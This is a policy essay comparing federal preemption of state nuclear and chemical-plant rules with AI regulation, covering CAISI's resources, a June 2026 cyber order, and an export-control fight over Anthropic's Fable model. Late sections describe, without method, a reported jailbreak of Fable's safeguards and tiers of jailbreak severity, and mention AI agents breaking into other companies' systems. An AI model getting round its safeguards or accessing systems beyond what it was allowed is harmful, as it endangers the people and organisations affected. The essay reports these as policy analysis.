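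The record of other reactors suggests that the state's limits were strict but not absurd. Of the eleven power reactors running in 1968, seven released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that federal rules allowed in water, and ten released less than 3.4 per cent of what the rules allowed in gases. In February 1970, Northern States agreed to comply with the state's limits while it challenged them in court. But both sides told the court that the plant could not start up without breaking some of the permit's terms.

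The federal government was divided over the challenge. Chet Holifield, a leading member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, argued that the AEC had greater expertise than any state and that the country needed uniform rules. Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, told the AEC that a state should have the right to impose stricter rules. The AEC wanted the Justice Department to join the case on the company's side, but the White House did not want to sue a state for setting its own standards, and the department stayed out.

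### Why Minnesota lost

In *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit ruled for the company by two votes to one. The judges agreed that the company could obey both the federal and state limits on radiation from reactors by following the stricter one. They also agreed that the Atomic Energy Act did not expressly displace state limits, so the state could lose only if Congress had displaced them by implication.

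The majority relied on the 1959 amendment. Congress had said that a state would have authority over certain materials while its agreement lasted, which would have been pointless if states already had that authority. It had also forbidden the AEC to hand over regulation of reactors to the states. The amendment protected the states' power to regulate for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards", and the majority took this to mean that states could not regulate radiation hazards. The committee's report said more directly that Congress did not intend the state and federal governments to regulate the same hazard.

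The court also argued that a state that controls a reactor's releases partly controls the reactor, because the releases depend on its design and operation. Minnesota's demands for particular filters and inspections support this argument. The majority reasoned that Congress had asked the AEC to balance safety against the growth of the industry, and that an "overprotective" state could upset that balance.

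Judge Van Oosterhout accepted in his dissent that a state might go too far. But the trial court had refused to hear evidence on whether Minnesota had done so, and nobody had tested whether the state's limits would hold back nuclear power. He also quoted an exchange from the 1959 hearings in which the committee's lawyer asked whether the bill should say explicitly that it displaced state regulation of reactors, and mentioned Minnesota by name. The AEC's lawyer preferred to leave the details to the courts because it was practically impossible to define where federal control began and ended. Congress took his advice, and the courts had to settle the matter 12 years later.

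The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without a full hearing. The case is good evidence that Congress can make federal control exclusive, but much weaker evidence that only the federal government knew enough to set the limits. The 8th Circuit cited Congress's findings on defence and quoted a scholar who thought states would be less well equipped to license reactors. But setting a limit on the iodine released from a chimney did not require a security clearance.

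### How the federal limits came down

The AEC's own regulatory staff were also moving towards lower limits. Forrest Western, who ran the division responsible for radiation standards, had suggested modest changes in July 1968. In March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou's report, he proposed cutting the radioactivity allowed in reactors' waste water to 1 per cent of the existing level. A later draft cut the limit for gases to 10 per cent. Walker, who worked for the agency that succeeded the AEC as nuclear regulator, thinks the timing suggests that the dispute with Minnesota was part of the reason for the stricter proposals.

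Theos Thompson, a nuclear engineer and the newest commissioner, led the opposition and raised serious technical objections. He argued that nobody had shown any harm at the existing limits, that plants needed some margin to keep running when equipment failed, and that inspectors might be unable to measure such low levels. Other parts of the AEC had different worries. The division that made plutonium for weapons expected tighter rules to spread to its own reactors at great expense. Another division, which planned to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, feared that lower limits would end that programme.

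The commissioners rejected major cuts in October 1969. Four months later, after more public criticism, they voted four to one for numerical goals of 1 to 2 per cent of the old limits for water and 3 to 6 per cent for gases. When they told Congress, Holifield said that the change would undercut him after all his efforts to defend the existing standards, and that he would stop supporting the AEC in Congress if it went ahead. The AEC dropped the numbers and in March 1970 announced only that plants must keep their releases "as low as practicable".

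In this episode the federal government had the relevant expertise, and its regulatory staff had used that expertise to recommend limits close to those of the state the government was fighting. Their advice failed because of the AEC's other duties and one powerful congressman's pride. When a single agency has exclusive control, anyone who can block that agency can block the rule for the whole country.

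In June 1971, while Minnesota's appeal was still pending, the AEC proposed numerical guides to what "as low as practicable" meant. It held 25 days of hearings on them between January 1972 and December 1973. Minnesota had lost the power to set limits, but it could still argue about what they should be as one of five main participants, along with the AEC's staff, General Electric, a group of utilities and a coalition of opponents.

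A draft decision in *As-Low-As-Practicable Proceeding, RM-50-2* (Nelson, 1974) described the new limits as "markedly lower" than the general radiation standards. It said that experience had shown reactors could meet them and that no new evidence had cast doubt on the old standards. The final guides of 1975 set targets for a neighbour's whole-body dose from each reactor of at most 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases. These federal targets were stricter than what Minnesota had wanted six years earlier.

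Minnesota's numbers were permit conditions, while the federal ones were goals for design and operation, and the 500-millirem limit remained in force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission insisted that the guides were not radiation protection standards. Minnesota's permit was also not the only influence on the AEC. The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the President, had already recommended keeping doses as low as practicable, and from 1969 several scientists' alarming claims about low-level radiation added to the pressure. Still, the state's unlawful permit seems to have hastened a change that the federal regulator later accepted as practicable.

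By then the AEC no longer existed. Its regulatory side had struggled to keep up with orders for new reactors. Between 1965 and 1970, its staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, according to Walker and Wellock, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

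Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and gave weapons and energy research to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split dealt with the AEC's conflict of interest without giving the states any power over reactor safety. Anyone designing a federal AI regulator also has to decide separately whether the agency should promote the industry it regulates and whether states should have power over safety. The first question is relevant to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and houses CAISI.

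### What the states could still do

Later Supreme Court cases showed that federal control of nuclear power was narrower than it had looked in 1971. California passed a law in 1976 that stopped utilities from building new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that the federal government controlled radiation safety, but that states kept their traditional power to decide whether they needed more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what it should cost. California said it feared the expense of reactors with nowhere to send their waste. The Court accepted this as the law's purpose, but said a ban based on safety would have failed.

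The rather odd result was that a state could refuse to have a reactor at all but couldn't require one to release less radiation. This also gave states a reason to describe their safety worries as financial ones.

*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) concerned whether a state could punish a company for conduct that the federal government regulated. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated there in 1974, shortly before she died in a car crash. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages under state law, on top of compensation. The Supreme Court ruled against the company by five votes to four, because Congress had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law. The majority recognised a tension in allowing such awards, since a large one can push a company to change its safety practices just as a regulation can, and the state could not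 have written that regulation.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company wanted to mine the largest known uranium deposit in the country, but Virginia had banned uranium mining. Federal law regulates uranium processing but leaves mining on private land to the states. The company claimed that Virginia's real concern was the radioactive waste from processing, which only the federal government could regulate. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 6–3, though no opinion had a majority. Three of the six justices refused on principle to search for the legislature's hidden motives.

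Exclusive federal control therefore covered the radiation hazard and left states with power over land, electricity and compensation. A similar AI law might stop Ohio from setting safety tests for frontier models but let it reject a data centre that would strain its power grid. Congress should ideally state in the law whether Ohio residents could sue a developer over a model that met every federal test, since the answer would depend on what it wrote about lawsuits.

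### Chemical plants

An attack can turn a chemical plant into a weapon, and fear of this became much more urgent after September 11, 2001. New Jersey, which has many chemical plants close to large populations, acted before Congress did. In 2005, it ordered plants to review their security and required the most hazardous plants to consider whether they could use safer chemicals or store smaller amounts of dangerous ones.

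Congress followed in October 2006 with a short provision in a spending bill. Under that provision, the Department of Homeland Security issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007. A plant that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it to the department, which then decided which plants were high-risk. Each high-risk plant had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met federal performance standards, and inspectors checked whether it followed the plan. The department could reject a plan that fell short, but it could not require a particular measure, such as a higher fence.

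This flexibility complicated the relationship with state law. The department wrote its rules to displace any state law that conflicted with the federal programme, hindered it or frustrated its purposes. A company could argue that New Jersey frustrated those purposes whenever the state required something Congress had left to companies to decide. The state's officials and members of Congress objected that a national minimum should not prevent a state with unusual risks from protecting itself.

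Congress sided with New Jersey in December 2007. It amended the law to let states adopt and enforce stricter chemical security rules unless there was an "actual conflict" with federal law, which made CFATS a federal minimum. Congress didn't think national security required exclusive federal control, even though security was the programme's whole purpose.

The chemical programme also used federal knowledge of threats that states and companies didn't have. The department checked the names of people with access to sensitive parts of the plants against the government's terrorist watch list. A state could require a plant to store less chlorine, but it couldn't tell the plant that a contractor was a suspected terrorist.

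The programme's weakness was that its legal authority expired unless Congress kept extending it. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. About 3,200 high-risk plants no longer had to follow their federal security plans. Inspections and watch-list checks stopped, and the government could offer only voluntary help. Congress still had not restored the programme two years later.

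New Jersey's rules did not depend on CFATS, so they survived the lapse. This illustrates the insurance argument for state regulation, but the protection was patchy because few states had comparable rules and none could replace the watch list. If Congress had made CFATS exclusive, New Jersey might have had to rebuild its rules after 2023. A federal AI law with an expiry date should therefore specify what happens to state law when it expires.

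### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators of nuclear and chemical plants can measure what they regulate, such as the weight of plutonium, the radioactivity leaving a chimney or the tonnes of chlorine a plant stores. The 1959 amendment could divide federal from state authority at the amount of material needed for a chain reaction because physics determines that amount. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for frontier models, but only a rough one. Stocktaking can also reveal a theft of plutonium, because the plant will have less than its records say, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the developer still has them.

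Minnesota's permit applied to one plant, and most of the cost would have fallen on the company and its customers in the upper Midwest. A state rule on AI training affects a developer's customers everywhere. The argument for uniform federal rules is therefore stronger for AI development than it was for Monticello's waste gas, even though Monticello is the precedent that favours federal control.

The origin of the expertise weakens the comparison between nuclear power and AI. The government paid for the first reactors, owned the laboratories and classified the results before it allowed a private industry to exist. As late as 1969, the AEC paid for about 90 per cent of the country's research on the health and environmental hazards of radiation, according to Walker. When Holifield said that the federal government knew more than Minnesota, it had spent more than 20 years building that advantage.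 Private companies developed frontier AI, and they know more than any government about how their own models work. An exclusive federal regulator would therefore have to get much of its information from the companies it regulated.

Chemical plants are closer to AI in this respect. The companies knew their equipment and the government knew about terrorists, so the security plan combined what they knew. A frontier developer's safety framework could do the same if federal officials who understood the threats had the power to reject a bad one.

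Frontier AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. An 18-month wait for a construction permit was frustrating for a utility, but the reactor would run for decades. A frontier model may be out of date before a review of that length is finished.

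## The federal agencies that test frontier models

When the Atomic Energy Commission argued with Minnesota, it had more than 20 years of research to draw on. CAISI, the main federal office that tests frontier AI models, dates from November 2023 and has a budget of about $15 million a year. It employs some very good evaluators, but it relies on developers' cooperation, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its results. Other agencies hold most of the secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that supporters of federal control have in mind.

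### CAISI's origins and powers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created under an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. President Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, and Kelly left within weeks.

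The institute continued under a new name, CAISI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He told CAISI to promote American innovation and look for threats in foreign AI, but he also asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might endanger national security. CAISI has carried on testing frontier models as it did under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which cites two people familiar with CAISI's role.

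CAISI has no statute of its own. Its tasks come from Lutnick and from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose recommendations aren't binding. A new secretary could therefore change CAISI's job with an announcement. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

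CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the other three, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them, without giving a reason.

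Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This matters because a model whose safeguards stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent may still contain the information, and an outside tester with only the public version can't easily tell whether it does.

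The often-quoted figure of more than 40 evaluations is NIST's own count, from the same announcement. NIST did not list the models or describe each test, and an evaluation can be anything from a set of questions to a long series of experiments.

### Staff and money

Press reports have put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its funding at $30 million since 2024. Both figures are hard to confirm. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work in 2026 but doesn't list CAISI's separately.

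Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI at NIST, according to a letter from House members that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, arrives at about $15 million a year by adding a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. These sums total $20 million, so the press figure would have to include earlier money. CAISI's budget will fall by a third if Congress doesn't replace the loan.

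The administration asked for more money for CAISI in its 2027 budget, which would give the centre $27 million and add 34 posts to NIST's AI programme, though two NIST officials put the total at $28 million in June 2026 (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). AI was the only NIST programme the administration proposed to expand. It wanted to cut the agency's overall budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, mostly by ending a programme that helps manufacturers and one-off projects that members of Congress had requested.

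The list of new posts gives some idea of how small the office is. It includes five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. None of the 34 job titles mentions biology, although biological threats are one reason the administration gave for the request. CAISI could borrow biologists from other agencies, or hire AI scientists who know some biology, but it would then depend on whoever was available. The highest salary is $169,279. The Institute for Progress assumes an average of $195,200 for technical staff and thinks senior researchers would need to be paid more than the normal civil service maximum.

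CAISI has trouble keeping people for reasons besides money. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models do what people intend. But in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs CAISI as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

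### How a test works

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, shows the skill involved in evaluating models. Most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. Scale wanted to know how models handle questions that an honest chemist and a poisoner might both ask. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that a user might ask how to synthesise a protein, for example, and that the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one.

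Experts put together the 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the questions, and experts judged how serious the possible misuse was.

The researchers tested frontier models and recorded whether each answer was correct, whether the model recognised that the question could have a harmful use, and whether it answered anyway. These measurements have to be read together, because a model that answers every dangerous question wrongly may do less harm than one that refuses nine out of ten and answers the tenth correctly.

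Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. For example, they should answer questions about a reaction that dye factories use every day much more often than questions about a reaction with hardly any use except to make a poison. Scale found no such pattern, and the models' ratings of the danger often differed from the experts'. If that is right, the models have learned to detect dangerous chemistry but not how to respond to it. A developer could use this finding to improve its safeguards.

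Agents are harder to test because the result depends partly on the software around the model, which gives it tools and lets it try again after a mistake. The Institute for Progress explains that evaluators have to try different set-ups to find the most a model can do. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved the problem by brute force, or failed only because the question had a flaw. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that earlier tests of an agent that books flights would have checked only whether it booked the right one, and would have missed a serious mistake along the way. No standard method yet exists for testing how safely agents behave.

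### What classified partners add

Scale's experts could recognise a dangerous answer from general knowledge of chemistry, but they probably didn't know enough about foreign weapons programmes to tell whether it would help a particular one. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant science is secret by law. A company may not be able to find out whether its model's answer is correct, since anyone qualified to check it would have to keep the result secret.

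In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is a program that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones about power stations or medicine. The NNSA supplied warning signs that it was able to share, and Anthropic turned them into software that could check conversations with its models. This let the government contribute its knowledge of threats without revealing secrets, and the NNSA didn't have to learn how to run a chatbot.

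CAISI is supposed to make this cooperation routine. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose specialists from across the government give feedback on its evaluations and sometimes take part in them. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings. The Institute for Progress expects that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers will usually need help from the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. In that arrangement, those agencies provide classified information, and CAISI provides the evaluation skill and the link to the companies.

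### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 changed that arrangement for one risk, hacking. The White House set short deadlines:

| Deadline | Who leads | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 (30 days) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives to strengthen civilian federal systems, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| 2 July 2026 (30 days) | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches |
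| 1 August 2026 (60 days) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and essential services such as water and electricity. The NSA is a military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

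The order does not specify which agency tests a model. Developers may give access to "the Federal Government", and the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called it a mystery that CAISI was not at least a joint leader, given its experience. He accepts that the NSA has the technical expertise but worries that putting an intelligence agency in charge may discourage allies from adopting American technology.

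Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. Some people in the industry thought this was too long, and Trump withdrew the draft at the last moment, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, doubts that companies will feel entirely free to refuse. After Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

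The arrangement has several gaps. It covers only models that a company plans to release, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without showing it to anyone outside the company. It has no procedure for resolving disagreements between a company and the government about whether a model is covered. For now, it also tests only cyber capabilities and leaves out biological weapons, which are perhaps the clearest case for federal responsibility.

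CISA has the largest practical job under the order and the fewest resources to spare. It had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in the spring of 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk, and CNAS puts the loss at about a third of the workforce. The administration has also proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million (GovExec, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*, 2026). The White House budget office accused CISA of focusing on censorship instead of protecting critical systems, and said the cut would return it to its main task.

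With a third fewer people, CISA will find it harder to help rural hospitals repair their computers. Even if the NSA knows exactly how an attacker would get in, someone still has to go to the hospital and install the patch. The Institute for Progress notes that CISA still had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, several weeks after its release. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS adds that many of these hospitals and utilities have barely caught up with the security practices of ten years ago, so early access to a frontier model may not do them much good.

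The White House announced on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the measurements it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

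There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could use published results to find the model best at breaking into power stations, and a developer that had seen a test could train its model to do badly on it. But James Sanders of CNAS points out that evaluators routinely publish their methods and results while withholding the questions, including for cyber risks. A secret threshold gives the NSA more freedom to decide which models to cover, but everyone else has to trust its judgment. Secrecy also makes it hard for state legislators to avoid duplicating federal work, because they can't find out what that work is.

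### Why CAISI's results went quiet

In June 2026, around the time of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Two months earlier, it had asked Congress for more money on the understanding that CAISI would publish more of them. The NIST budget measures CAISI's performance by the number of evaluation reports it publishes. The target for 2027 was eight if Congress provided the increase and four if it didn't.

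Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to two White House officials (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and praised its expertise, but he objected because private researchers and companies also use CAISI's findings. CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that described serious security weaknesses and compared the models with American ones. Businesses could use these evaluations to choose something safer. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

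This strong objection came from someone who broadly shares the administration's aims. Keeping an evaluation secret may be sensible if it describes how to attack a power station, but it makes less sense if the evaluation warns American companies that a foreign model is easy to hijack, because the warning helps only the companies that receive it.

Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. AP reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication by November. Scale published DualChem in October, but Scale is a private company and the test was its own.

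CAISI's independence is also less certain than it was. Officially, it reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring CAISI more of the influence and money it needs. The former officials were anonymous and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions, so it is hard to know how much has changed in practice.

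The halt also weakens a common argument for federal control, which is that states and sector regulators can rely on federal test results instead of building their own laboratories. Regulators, such as those that oversee hospitals, can do this only if the federal agencies share their results with them.

### The British institute and the cost of catching up

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan and AP counts only the $10 million from Congress, but both imply that the British institute spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

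The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. It seems to have more influence because other parts of the government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, use its work, and because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer also looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

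This comparison is suggestive, but it may be unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported problems privately. Still, it is odd that most of the public evidence of government testing of American models comes from Britain.

The Institute for Progress has estimated the cost of closing the gap. It listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick had given CAISI, estimated how many people each task would need, and budgeted about $350,000 a year per person, including overheads. It also spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at the British institute.

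A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but it would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies. The administration's request of $27 million would pay for roughly this version. An office able to carry out all of CAISI's tasks would cost up to $84 million a year, including about $25 million for developing tests and standards and about $14 million for running tests and monitoring the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger office with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

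These estimates come from people who want CAISI to grow, and they depend heavily on what it is asked to do. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure isn't very useful, since testing a model costs about the same however large the government is. The $84 million estimate is more persuasive because it is based on actual tasks, and it is close to what Britain already spends and roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Several bills in Congress would increase CAISI's funding and establish it in law.

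More money alone would not give the government what the companies know. The Institute for Progress describes a large knowledge gap between industry and government, because developers keep much of what they learn about their models secret from competitors. The release of Mythos illustrated the problem. The White House had to set up a task force hurriedly, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Officials had been warned for more than a year that models were approaching Mythos's level of hacking ability, but they still had to react after the release.

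Chilukuri makes a similar point about the June order, arguing that as long as companies can decide whether to cooperate, security depends on "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". He thinks the voluntary arrangement can work for a while, but not indefinitely. Federal evaluators can see an unreleased model because its developer lets them, and they may learn how it was trained only if the developer tells them. A state agency would be in much the same position. The federal government's real advantage over a state is that it can combine what a developer shows it with its own secret information.

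### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump met industry executives and they signed the White House accord. The companies promised to use independent auditors and to ensure their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and AP reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises.

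The accord also leaves CAISI's role unclear. If companies hire their own auditors, the government has not said whether it would check the auditors' work, repeat it or test for things that auditors can't. Private auditors can be excellent, but a company can limit what they see or stop using them.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the President and his chief of staff. None of its leaders is from NIST. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that by choosing Clayton and the Pentagon official, the administration is treating model safety as a security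 matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton on foreign interference and fraud (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

Clayton has said that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). His priority is a process for companies to report incidents promptly and for agencies to respond to them. The force, which can only make recommendations, is considering whether those reports should be compulsory. That would be a considerable change from the June order's voluntary approach. The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the President.

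## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily, but in June 2026 the federal government used an older power, export control, to compel one developer, Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and within five hours Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Supporters of federal control can point out that no state could have acted so quickly. But the government published no evidence for the order, and its main legal argument was doubtful.

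### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first of its Mythos models to 12 technology and financial firms through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By early June, about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

The programme's growth had already caused trouble. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that officials approved a list of 111 new organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked, and the firm named in press accounts denied any link with China.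 According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable with Anthropic and approved its release.

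Two days later, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else, but a source in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

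Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm in Washington, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running at 5.21 pm, when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy of the letter, reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The restriction applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for all users by about 10 pm.

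The two sides negotiated for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for that model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

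### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how that might happen or what had changed since the release three days earlier.

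David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, gave a fuller public explanation. He said that a trusted partner had shown a serious weakness in Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another worry, that China could copy the model through distillation, training a new model on an existing one's answers.

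Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that the flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight included smaller and older models, and some from other companies.

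Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The mildest jailbreaks may release only some of those harmless answers. A more serious one may release a single dangerous ability, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, releases a whole range of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the mildest group, but the government acted as though it were much worse.

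There was no agreed scale for settling the question. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily someone could learn the method. If the eight weaker models could do the same thing, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, however easy it was to use.

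Anthropic's tests deserve some caution because the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $900 billion. But it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions, but their letter is weaker evidence about the finding because Amazon's report was not public.

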